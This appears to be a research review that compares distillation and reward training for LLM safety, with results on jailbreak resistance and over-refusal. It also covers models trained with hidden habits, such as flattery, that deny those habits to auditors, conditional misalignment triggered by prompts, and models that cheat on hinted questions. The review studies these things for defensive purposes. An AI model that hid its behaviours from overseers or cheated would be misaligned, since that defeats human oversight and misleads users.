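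Fu and colleagues cite this work as showing that dense supervision teaches safety better than a sparse reward does, but one very small model is too little evidence for that conclusion. The combined measure also counts refusals of harmless requests as failures, and nothing in the reward discouraged those refusals.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on three reasoning models. Their GRPO reward was better designed, since Llama Guard scored answers to harmful requests and GPT-4o scored answers to harmless ones. They also included STAR-1, which applies SFT on 1,000 answers that a larger model wrote using safety policies. In the table, the first three columns cover 250 jailbreak prompts. The other columns are averages over the three models, and "all harmful requests" combines the jailbreaks with three other test sets.

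| Training (scores in %) | Jailbreaks resisted, Qwen3-1.7B | Jailbreaks resisted, Qwen3-4B | Jailbreaks resisted, R1-Distill-7B | All harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 57.6 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers (STAR-1) | 81.6 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 91.0 | 21.7 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 88.1 | 9.7 | 65.9 |
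| Off-policy distillation (ThinkSafe) | 67.2 | 91.6 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 74.0 | 88.4 | 68.4 | 84.4 | 5.4 | 66.8 |
| OPSA | 84.0 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 9.9 | 66.4 |
| EOPSA | 88.0 | 98.0 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 9.0 | 67.6 |

GRPO resisted more jailbreaks than ThinkSafe or basic on-policy distillation in all three models, which is some evidence that reward produces sturdier refusal. It beat basic on-policy distillation by 3.6, 7.2 and 4.0 points, but with 250 prompts, only the 7.2-point lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. GRPO also refused almost twice as many harmless requests as basic on-policy distillation, so part of its lead may come from refusing more often in general. Llama Guard both supplied the reward and judged the safety tests, which should have favoured GRPO.

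OPSA and EOPSA then did better than GRPO, except that OPSA and GRPO nearly tied on jailbreaks of Qwen3-4B. EOPSA, Liu and colleagues' own method, had the same teacher, training data and number of steps as basic on-policy distillation, and differed only in which parts of the student's answers it used. R1-Distill-7B's resistance to jailbreaks was 68.4% with basic distillation, slightly below GRPO, and 93.6% with EOPSA, 21 points above GRPO. The details of distillation therefore mattered more here than the choice between distillation and reward.

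GRPO might improve with the same attention, but in this study it was a baseline that nobody refined in a similar way. OPSA, ThinkSafe and STAR-1 also ran with their original settings, and OPSA and ThinkSafe used about twenty times as much data as EOPSA. Liu and colleagues used their adaptive attacks only on the distilled models, so the comparison with reward learning covers only fixed prompts.

### Corrections that come too late

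On-policy distillation relies on the teacher to correct the student's answer when it starts to go wrong. Liu and colleagues tested how far into an answer the teacher can still do this. They had the untrained student write the first part of an answer to a harmful request and the safety-prompted teacher continue it. The teacher rescue rate, the share of these combined answers that a judge considered safe, fell sharply as the student's part grew longer.

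The teacher's predictions depend on the student's text as well as on the safety prompt. After a few words of compliance, the safety prompt can still make "But" or "Wait" the most likely continuation. After several hundred words, the text looks like a helpful answer in progress, so the teacher assigns high probability to more of the same, and training reinforces the harmful answer. Part of the fall occurs simply because the judge evaluates the whole answer, and a late refusal doesn't remove dangerous details that the student has already given.

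EOPSA therefore starts with short answers. It measures the teacher's rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and trains on the longest length where that rate is at least 75%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps, when the student's openings had become safer. Longer answers then let the student practise staying safe for longer.

The second change had a larger effect. About 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the divergence between student and teacher, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. Many reflected incidental wording differences caused by the safety prompt. EOPSA trains only on tokens where the teacher's output shifts from helping to hesitating, starts to consider the user's intent, or names a risk.

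| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests resisted (%) | Tokens trained on per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic on-policy distillation | 83.5 | 654 |
| With the length limit | 86.1 | 473 |
| With the token filter | 89.2 | 9 |
| With both (EOPSA) | 91.2 | 7 |

EOPSA improved refusal by keeping the teacher's signal on only about seven tokens per answer and discarding the rest, which complicates the argument that distillation works because its signal is dense. The teacher's advantage over a single score seems to be that it identifies the few words that matter.

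Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the basic method that replaces the frozen teacher with the latest student every 100 steps. Resistance rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. This is consistent with the algebra linking distillation to reward, which predicts overshoot when the teacher is updated to match the student.

### Distilling a policy, then rewarding it

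Developers can also use one method after the other. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this sequence for o1 and the company's other early reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then used off-policy prompt distillation to train the model on the relevant safety policies, including the teacher's reasoning about them, after filtering the answers with a reward model that could see the policies. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring new answers.

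The teacher and the judge used the same written policies, so the reward reinforced the behaviour that distillation had introduced. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. In one example, o1 decoded a request that a user had hidden in a simple cipher, noticed the trick and declined. But o1 was trained with both distillation and reward, and it also reasoned at length before answering, which OpenAI considers important in itself, so we can't tell from this result how much either kind of training contributed.

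Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the distillation stage on smaller open models. They gave seven reasoning models safety policies and trained six ordinary models on the resulting reasoning and refusals. They also attacked two of the trained models with prompts that another model revised up to eight times. The attack succeeded 88% of the time against the original Llama 3.2 1B and 68% against the distilled version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate fell from 68% to 18%.

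Distillation from a policy can make a model much more resistant to adversarial prompts, but it does not do so reliably. The two students differed in size, model family and teacher, and any of these might explain why one gained so much more. Across all the teacher-student pairs tested, the student's safety did not rise steadily with the teacher's size or capability.

When the distilled models gave unsafe answers, they seemed to be reverting to the behaviour of the original model, before distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that many failures came from requests the model answered safely more than half the time. Unsafe answers also tended to produce internal activity closer to the original model's. Picking the answer least like the original model reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three fixed benchmarks.

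Pathmanathan and Huang then added a GRPO stage, and the same selection method still reduced successful attacks by 22% to 48%. Reward training after distillation had therefore not removed the old behaviour either. Selection made almost no difference against the eight-round attack, where the rates were 66% and 18%. They did not train a model on reward alone, so they could not test whether that would preserve less of the old model's behaviour.

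### Putting attacks into the training data

The training described so far mostly uses harmful requests and relies on refusal carrying over to new disguises. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead put the disguise in the student's prompt. The teacher is given the same request stated plainly and scores the student's answer to the disguised version. It needs no safety instruction because it already refuses the plain request.

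Three models were trained on-policy on 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions and tested on 100 others. An SFT version of each model learned to answer each jailbroken request with the refusal that the teacher had given to the plain one. Before training, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was at most 1% in the on-policy versions and 4% in the SFT versions.

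Han and colleagues found a gap between the SFT and on-policy versions when they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and rewarded the attacker for success. The attackers succeeded on 12% of new requests against the SFT version of Qwen3-4B and 4% against that of Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% against the on-policy versions. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the two versions resisted about equally, but the SFT version refused many more harmless requests and its scores on three general benchmarks fell to single digits. Han and colleagues report the SFT versions' average resistance as 87% in one place and about 95% in another, so the size of the overall gap is unclear. They made no comparison with reward training.

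*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) goes further by renewing the attacks as the student improves. In each round, several attack methods search for prompts that break the current student. The student answers those prompts, and a judge identifies the harmful answers. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model that receives only the original request, then scores those answers. For the Llama model, the teacher also receives an instruction to refuse. The student trains on ordinary conversations at the same time, to keep it from refusing everything.

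Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared this with distributional adversarial training, an earlier method that trains a model on attacked requests paired with fixed refusals. In the table, a harmful request counts as broken if any of five attack methods succeeded. The harmless prompts contain words that might sound dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Training (scores in %) | Requests broken, Qwen2.5-14B | Requests broken, Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts answered, Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless prompts answered, Llama-3-8B |
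|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 44 | 47 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Adversarial self-distillation | 14 | 8 | 31.2 | 44.0 |

Attacks succeeded on far fewer requests with the new method. On Llama, it reduced helpfulness no more than the earlier method did. The Qwen model trained with it refused more than two thirds of the harmless prompts, which would make it unusable for many purposes. This tendency to refuse also explains some of the Qwen model's resistance, but how much is unknown.

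The models also responded differently when Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer. The Qwen model from the earlier method no longer refused at all, though it seldom went on to help and usually repeated itself or stopped. The self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases.

They explain this with a proof about training on fixed refusals. Such training checks the model's predictions only along the text of those refusals. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model can learn a separate response to every stretch of text. In a real network, training on one stretch also affects responses to others, so recovery may improve anyway, but the training doesn't ensure it.

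On-policy distillation can provide this guarantee at the points the student reaches. Let K be the KL divergence between the student's continuation from some point and the teacher's. Their chances of recovering then differ by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, the student's chance is within ten percentage points of the teacher's. If K is 2 or more, the bound is too loose to be informative. Matching the teacher perfectly also doesn't help if the teacher can't recover, and the falling rescue rate that Liu and colleagues measured suggests that it often can't when it starts deep into a harmful answer.

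These studies offer some evidence on whether the choice of attacks matters more than the training method. Han and colleagues' SFT and on-policy versions did about equally well on fixed jailbreaks like those in their training data. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained an SFT model on successive rounds of attacks. After three rounds, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of harmless prompts. Given enough attacks to train on, either form of distillation can teach a model to resist them. On-policy training helps more with keeping the model helpful and with resisting attacks it has not seen.

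The comparison with earlier adversarial training does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the attacks used in training. The largest improvement on Qwen came against an attacker model that revises its prompts, whose success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Self-distillation had trained on that same attack, while the earlier method obtained its attacks differently. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the earlier method's Qwen model two rounds of self-distillation, attacks succeeded on only 1% of requests, perhaps because the model had by then trained on both kinds of attack. They note that the training does not correct weaknesses the attacks never find.

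Researchers could separate the effect of attack coverage from that of training method by training one model with GRPO and another by distillation on the same changing pool of attacks. GRPO might start slowly, since it learns nothing from an attack that works every time, whereas a teacher that sees the plain request can correct the student's first answer. But GRPO would not need a teacher that can stop partway through a harmful answer, because if the student ever stopped in time by itself, the reward could reinforce that behaviour.

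## What happens when the distilled prompt is shown again

A student that has fully absorbed a prompt should behave the same way whether or not it sees that prompt. This matters because a company that switches to a distilled model may leave the old instructions in its system prompt.

Restoring the prompt helped in an early test. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) distilled prompts into Llama 3 off-policy, using forward KL. With the prompt restored, the student often did better than the original model with the same prompt. On GSM8K, the student scored 81.0% with worked examples in its prompt, compared with Meta's published score of 79.6% for the original.

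*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the on-policy method of Ye and colleagues to 14 combinations of model and task, covering medical questions, hate-speech classification, two grid games and mathematics. In eight of the 14, the student showed clear context-induced degradation, meaning it was less accurate with the prompt than without it.

### What the training leaves open

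On-policy prompt distillation minimizes KL(student without prompt, teacher with prompt). This objective does not include the student's behaviour with the prompt, but that behaviour still changes because the student uses the same weights with and without the prompt.

In the refusal example, the distilled student refuses at a rate of 0.9 without the prompt. When the prompt is shown again, the rate could rise to 0.997, stay at 0.9 or fall to 0.5, and the loss would be zero in all three cases.

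Bhargava and colleagues describe showing the prompt again as amplifying it. Amplifying a prompt may help when it demonstrates how to work through mathematics problems, but amplifying one that calls for caution could make a model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues did not test whether amplification explains their results. The two studies also differ in who wrote the training text, the direction of the divergence and how many weights they trained, and any of these might explain why they disagree.

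### Three patterns

Wang and colleagues measured the damage with a quantity they call harm:

harm = P(wrong with the prompt | correct without it)

Suppose a student answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the prompt, and restoring the prompt makes eight of those answers wrong. Harm is then 8/80, or 10%. If the prompt also corrects eight other answers, accuracy stays at 80%, so harm can be high even when accuracy does not change.

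In the eight degraded combinations, harm was fairly high and accuracy fell, by 0.1 to 2.1 points in four of them and by 9.5 to 18.2 points in the other four. In some of the remaining six, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it. In the others, the prompt made little difference. Qwen3-8B on medical questions, one of the steadiest students, had almost nothing to absorb because its prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant".

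The table shows four of the combinations. In FrozenLake, a player crosses a small grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. Its prompt explains the symbols and recommends short, safe paths. Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle. Each model was its own teacher except in the last row, where Qwen3-4B was the teacher for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Scores in % | Before, no prompt | Before, with prompt | After, no prompt | After, with prompt | Harm |
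|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |

The medical result is the most convincing. The prompt told the model to analyse the options carefully and explain its choice. It raised accuracy by 13.2 points before distillation, but showing it again afterwards lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. Out of every 100 questions, showing it again spoiled about twelve correct answers and fixed about two wrong ones. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the test had 500 questions and the model always gave its most probable answer.

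The FrozenLake result for Qwen3-4B is weaker. Distillation had not improved the student's unprompted play, so it is unclear whether the student had absorbed the prompt that then lowered its win rate. The student also played each of the 128 games only once with the prompt and once without, choosing its moves partly at random, so some wins would turn into losses on a replay even if nothing changed. If all the boards were equally hard, a replay without the prompt would lose 36% of the games won the first time, not far below the reported harm of 41.2%. Wang and colleagues give no replay figure. The drop in the win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% does not have this problem, but it is only about twice its standard error on a single set of games.

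In Sokoban, the student's prompted score fell only slightly, from 43.0% to 40.6%, while its unprompted score rose above it. The prompt included the solution to one board, which could mislead a player facing a different one.

When Wang and colleagues distilled the hate-speech prompt from Qwen3-8B into students of three sizes, harm rose with student size. Larger students also wrote longer answers, averaging 80 tokens for the smallest and 97 for the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that small differences between prompted and unprompted behaviour build up over a longer answer, but they have not tested this.

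### Anchoring the prompted answer

Their repair, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β · KL(student without prompt, student with prompt)

The student writes an answer without the prompt, as before. The program then computes the student's probabilities for the same answer with the prompt, and training pulls these towards the unprompted probabilities. This term keeps the unprompted probabilities fixed, so training can reduce the gap only by changing how the student behaves when it sees the prompt. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5 in most runs.

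The √(K/2) bound on recovery from a harmful opening also applies here, so a small divergence limits how much restoring the prompt can change average accuracy.

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all of them was 7.2 points. For the same four combinations, the scores after distillation with anchoring were:

| Scores in % | No prompt | With prompt | Harm |
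|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.3 | 50.5 | 8.1 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

A more obvious fix is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. A student that matched perfectly would give the same answers in both conditions, but an imperfect one can come fairly close to the teacher in each while its own two sets of answers remain far apart. When Wang and colleagues tried this training on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, prompted accuracy fell sharply to about 66% after ten steps, then gradually recovered.

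Anchoring made results worse for Qwen3-1.7B on FrozenLake. After ordinary distillation, the prompt still raised this student's win rate by 13.1 points. Anchoring removed that benefit, lowering the prompted win rate from 86.5% to 70.1%, and raised the unprompted win rate by only 1.1 points. Anchoring relies on the unprompted answer being the better one to copy, which is not true when the student can still learn from the prompt. In the other exception, Qwen3-8B on mathematics, harm rose only slightly, from 7.1% to 7.5%.

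Anchoring also trains a model to ignore part of its input. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model then becomes more likely to ignore other instructions, including ones that oppose the distilled prompt.

### What a reward-trained model would have to show

Wang and colleagues ran each experiment once, on student models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every task had a right answer or a winning outcome. Even in the safety task, the models only classified other people's messages, so the study does not show whether a distilled value such as honesty weakens when its prompt is shown again.

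It also had no reward-trained arm, and there is no obvious reason why reward training would avoid the problem. If a model practises without a prompt, the reward gives it no information about how to behave with one.

To compare the two methods, researchers could train Llama-3.2-3B on the same medical questions, without the prompt, by rewarding correct answers. They would stop training when the model reached the distilled student's 74.8% accuracy, then show it the medical prompt. If its accuracy also fell by about 9.5 points, the likely cause would be training without a prompt, regardless of the source of the feedback. If the prompt helped or made no difference, the two methods would differ. With 500 questions, the reward-trained model would have to lose less than about five points for the gap between the methods to exceed two standard errors. The researchers would also need several training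 runs per method, and an unrelated prompt of similar length to check whether any added text lowers accuracy as much.

The nearest existing evidence comes from *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents with a version of GRPO while removing written advice, called skills, from their prompts in stages. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its 3-billion-parameter model completed 87.9% of tasks without the skills and 86.3% with them restored. In WebShop, a simulated shop, restoring the skills lowered success by three tasks out of 128 for both that model (66.4% to 64.1%) and a larger one (74.2% to 71.9%).

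These losses are much smaller than the worst ones after distillation. But the agents had already practised with the skills in their prompts and been rewarded for succeeding that way. The distilled students had no such practice, so the comparison is biased in favour of reward.

### Training with the prompt left in place

Lu and colleagues also trained a version without the staged removal, dropping a skill from the prompt only if it did not help. This version completed 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks with the skills but only 72.6% without them, less than the 78.9% achieved by a model that was never given the skills. Another version, which kept every skill throughout training, lost 12.3 points when the skills were removed. Both versions had come to depend partly on the prompt. This is an example of conditionalization, in which a trained behaviour appears mainly when the input contains something that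 was constant during training. It is the reverse of the problem in distillation, since here performance falls when the prompt is removed.

Conditionalization also occurs with SFT. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters attempt tasks with a skill in the prompt, and kept the successful attempts. They trained one copy of each model on these attempts with the skill still in the prompt, and another with the skill removed (off-policy prompt distillation). When they tested both copies without the skill, the distilled one did better on all three benchmarks, by 3.8 to 8.0 points. The advantage grew to between 11.0 and 28.8 points when they trained only a small set of added weights.

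The learned behaviour depended only partly on the prompt, though, and most of it remained after the prompt was removed. On ALFWorld, the smaller model completed 39.4% of tasks before training, 76.3% after training with the skill left in, and 83.9% after distillation.

The distilled models had a different fault. In 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts, they cited instructions they could not see. One agent looking for a lamp began, "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". The student learned this from the teacher, which had written similar sentences when the skill was in its prompt. Asking the teacher not to mention the skill made the problem worse, partly because the teacher then mentioned the ban. Excluding these sentences from the loss reduced false references by 72.5% to 94.6% without significantly lowering the success rate. Further training with GRPO reduced them much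 less, because the reward depended only on completing the task.

Liu and colleagues also compared distillation with reward training from scratch. GRPO reached 92.0% on ALFWorld and produced no false references, but training took 5.65 hours, versus 1.26 for off-policy distillation. On-policy self-distillation collapsed to zero in its only run. The study tested the trained models only without the skill, so the results can't show which method works better when the skill is shown again.

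Conditionalization can also hide bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting, which describes the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training, may work partly by tying that behaviour to the prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of harmful advice, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of the misaligned answers under the training prompt may simply be the models following an instruction to be evil.

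Other prompts also brought the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal activity under each prompt was to its activity on the training examples. This similarity correlated more strongly with the rate of misaligned answers than similarity of the prompts' text did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67).

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that training on the model's own outputs reduces this effect but does not remove it. Including reasoning in the training examples had a similar benefit. They trained only with SFT, so they did not test whether reward would tie bad behaviour to a prompt as strongly. They also found that even an ordinary training prompt can act as a trigger. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than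 0.4% of the time in standard tests. With a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 22.3%.

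## Contrary instructions, recovery of the text and later training

Restoring the original prompt is an easy test because the student has already learned the behaviour it calls for. A system prompt can also call for the opposite behaviour. For example, a company might distil a model to admit uncertainty, and a customer might then tell it to sound certain at all times.

Whether a model should follow an instruction that contradicts its distilled behaviour depends on the behaviour. A model distilled to give short answers should write at length when a user asks, but one distilled to be honest should not lie on request. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to give weight to the wishes of developers and users, but want its support for human oversight to withstand arguments that harmful behaviour is justified.

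### Instructions that oppose the training

No published study appears to have trained one model by distillation and another by reward, then given both the same opposing instruction. Maiya and colleagues prompted models with distilled characters to drop their personas, and those characters held up better than ones created by a system prompt alone, but the study included no reward-trained model. OpenAI tested beneficial traits under hostile character prompts in a reward-trained model, without a distilled model for comparison.

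A fair comparison would also need the model from before distillation. Suppose distillation raises a model's refusal rate from 0.2 to 0.9, and an instruction to always comply brings it back to 0.2. This would not show that the instruction had undone the training, because the instruction would affect the original model too. If it divides the odds of refusing by 36 in both models, the original's rate falls from 0.2 to 0.007. The distilled model then still refuses about 29 times as often as the original under the same instruction.

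Ordinary system prompts can weaken habits a model picked up in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unintended habits, then repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The habits became much rarer and harder to reproduce but did not disappear. The prompts may oppose the habits directly, since they describe the intended behaviour in detail, or the extra text may suppress them in some other way. Claude's training includes both SFT and reward, so the result doesn't show whether habits learned from SFT or from reward are easier to override.

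Training can also make a model ignore instructions it should follow, as it did with the renamed moves in Sokoban. On-policy distillation may cause a related problem with facts. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) changes the decisive evidence in a document and checks whether a distilled model's answer changes with it. As the title suggests, a distilled model can get better at answering from documents while its answers depend less on what the documents contain. In both cases the model follows what it learned in training over the text it is given, though ignoring a changed fact is not the same as ignoring a contrary instruction.

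### Beliefs about a character

One hypothesis about how easily a prompt can override training comes from an online discussion of documents that describe an AI's behaviour. A language model can write in the voice of many characters, including the assistant. Training on new evidence about the assistant may mainly change what the model predicts this character will do, and have less effect on what all its characters share. Reward training on difficult tasks may instead build new skills, such as following a plan the model has written for itself. Any character could then have those skills, along with any bad habits that came with them.

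The same reasoning might apply to prompt distillation, since thousands of answers from an honest assistant are also evidence about what the assistant is like. If so, asking the model to play someone else should remove much of the distilled behaviour but leave behaviour learned from reward in place.

The hypothesis comes with a suggested test. Researchers would take a model that plays at least two characters, or writes two distinct kinds of text, and train only one of them, using documents in one run and reward in another. They would then measure how much the other had changed. The most important variable might be how hard the reward training pushes the model to learn new skills. Covering prompt distillation would require a third run, in which a prompted teacher supplies the trained character's answers.

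Some existing evidence fits the distillation half of the hypothesis. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They trained one set by off-policy prompt distillation, prompting a version of Claude to act as PRISM-4 with the habit and then training Llama on the resulting conversations. For another set, they trained Llama on 40,000 documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the habit. Both sets showed the habits when a system prompt told them they were PRISM-4 without mentioning the habit. Training can therefore attach behaviour to a named character, but the study does not report whether the habits vanished under another name. Anthropic's finding that Claude misbehaved more under a random name also suggests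 that the character matters.

The half about reward is harder to accept as a general rule. The experiments with inoculation prompting suggest that reward training can also change a model's idea of its own character. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its "understanding of who Claude is", and they do not limit this to one method. In their example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

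The hypothesis may therefore be more about how hard the behaviour is than about the training method. Most models can already say "I don't know" when prompted to, so neither method has to teach them a new skill to make them say it more often. Rewarding honesty might change the assistant character in much the same way as distilling it from a prompt, and both methods might fail when the model plays a different character.

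### Getting the text back out

Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce large parts of its constitution word for word. Direct training on the document would explain this more simply than a distilled prompt leaving a copy of itself in the weights. Kutasov and colleagues describe training on documents about the constitution, and Askell and Carlsmith write that the constitution itself plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic has also released the constitution for anyone to copy, so newer models could have learned it from the web.

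In prompt distillation, the student learns from the prompt's effects on the teacher but never receives the prompt itself. Suppose a teacher gives exactly the same probabilities on every training question whether its prompt says "say when you are unsure" or "never sound more confident than you are". Students trained under the two prompts would then be identical, and nobody could tell from the weights which wording the developer had used. The text can reach the student only if the teacher repeats it. Teachers sometimes do, as Claude did in Anthropic's honeypot transcripts, but they usually pass on only fragments.

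A reward can be just as hard to recover. GRPO only compares scores within a group, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 have the same effect as scores of 10, 5 and 0, and the trained model can't be used to work out which scale the developer chose. If the judge had written criteria, they were never in the student's input either. No study appears to have tried to recover both a distilled prompt and a judge's criteria from comparable models.

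*AuditBench* comes closest for distilled models, though it has no reward-trained ones. Both the distilled models and those trained on documents often admitted to their hidden habits when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them not to, using either SFT on cleaned-up answers or a method that also penalized the original confessions. Confessions became much rarer, but the models trained on documents still confessed more readily. After the SFT version of this training, a language model investigating only through ordinary conversation identified the habit in about 40% of attempts on document-trained models and about 34% on distilled ones. The documents state the habit outright, while the conversations used for distillation only demonstrate it, which would explain the difference. But the amounts and kinds of text also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training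 method.

The researchers could recover some features of the training data without the model admitting to its habit. One distilled model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator made this model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The initial training had scored only its predictions of the assistant's messages, so it had learned something about the users in its training data without being directly trained to write their messages. The investigator identified the habit in 14 of 16 attempts with this technique.

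The experiment also shows that a model can keep a habit it no longer states. Training against confessions made the models less likely to state their habits, yet every model still showed its habit more strongly than the original Llama did. A model can also state principles it doesn't act on, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of the constitution tended to behave better, but more training on the same documents could explain both the better recall and the better behaviour. Asking a model for its principles is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

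### Fine-tuning after suppression

Developers often keep training a model after shaping its behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, from Princeton, the University of Illinois and Thinking Machines) most directly tests whether reward makes behaviour last longer under later training. It compares SFT with reward training but includes no prompt distillation. Its SFT examples came from other models, GPT-5 in one experiment and Claude Opus in the other.

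The researchers first made two kinds of misbehaving model. One kind cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that an expert had chosen (E). Without a hint, it answered normally. The other kind had learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, without any trigger. For instance, when a user said they were bored, it suggested taking expired medication.

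They then tried several ways of removing each behaviour, keeping the number of questions and updates the same:

- SFT trained the cheating model on 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. For the insecure-code model, it used 500 safe answers to general questions.
- GRPO gave the cheating model +1 for the right answer and −1 for the one in the hint. For the insecure-code model, GPT-4o-mini scored how well-behaved each answer was.
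- PEARL, the researchers' own method, added a step to GRPO. It took the opening of a bad answer, for example one that had already decided to trust the hint, and rewarded the model for recovering from there.
- Prefix-SFT also started from the opening of a bad answer, but trained the model on a fixed correction.

Finally, they fine-tuned the repaired models again, either on the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table shows how often hints misled the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B on questions that it answered correctly without a hint. Before any repair, the rate was 70.3%.

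| Repair method (% misled by hints) | After repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Ordinary GRPO produced a repair no more durable than SFT's. Reward training produced a more durable one only when the model also practised recovering from bad openings, as in PEARL. Adding the same practice to SFT (Prefix-SFT) did not help, perhaps because it taught one fixed correction, while PEARL let the model find its own.

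The methods ranked differently on the smaller Qwen3-4B. GRPO alone failed to repair it, leaving it misled 74.8% of the time and much worse at ordinary questions. A short round of SFT beforehand fixed this, probably because the model then gave some honest answers for the reward to reinforce. After training on 2,000 cheating examples, the SFT repair held up better than PEARL's. The unrelated training cut the failed GRPO model's rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. Practice at reasoning apparently removed most of the cheating by itself, so the unrelated training is not a useful test of durability for this model.

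### Reward and broader misbehaviour

Reward training looked better on the model with no particular trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired models on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code and sampled 800 answers to eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but because it had also supplied the reward, the researchers had three other models judge them too. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of SFT first.

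| Judge (% misaligned, before → after 18,000 insecure-code examples) | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.2 → 6.3 | 1.0 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.3 → 13.3 | 1.4 → 6.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.8 → 17.1 | 0.5 → 13.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 12.1 → 13.3 | 2.9 → 9.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 |

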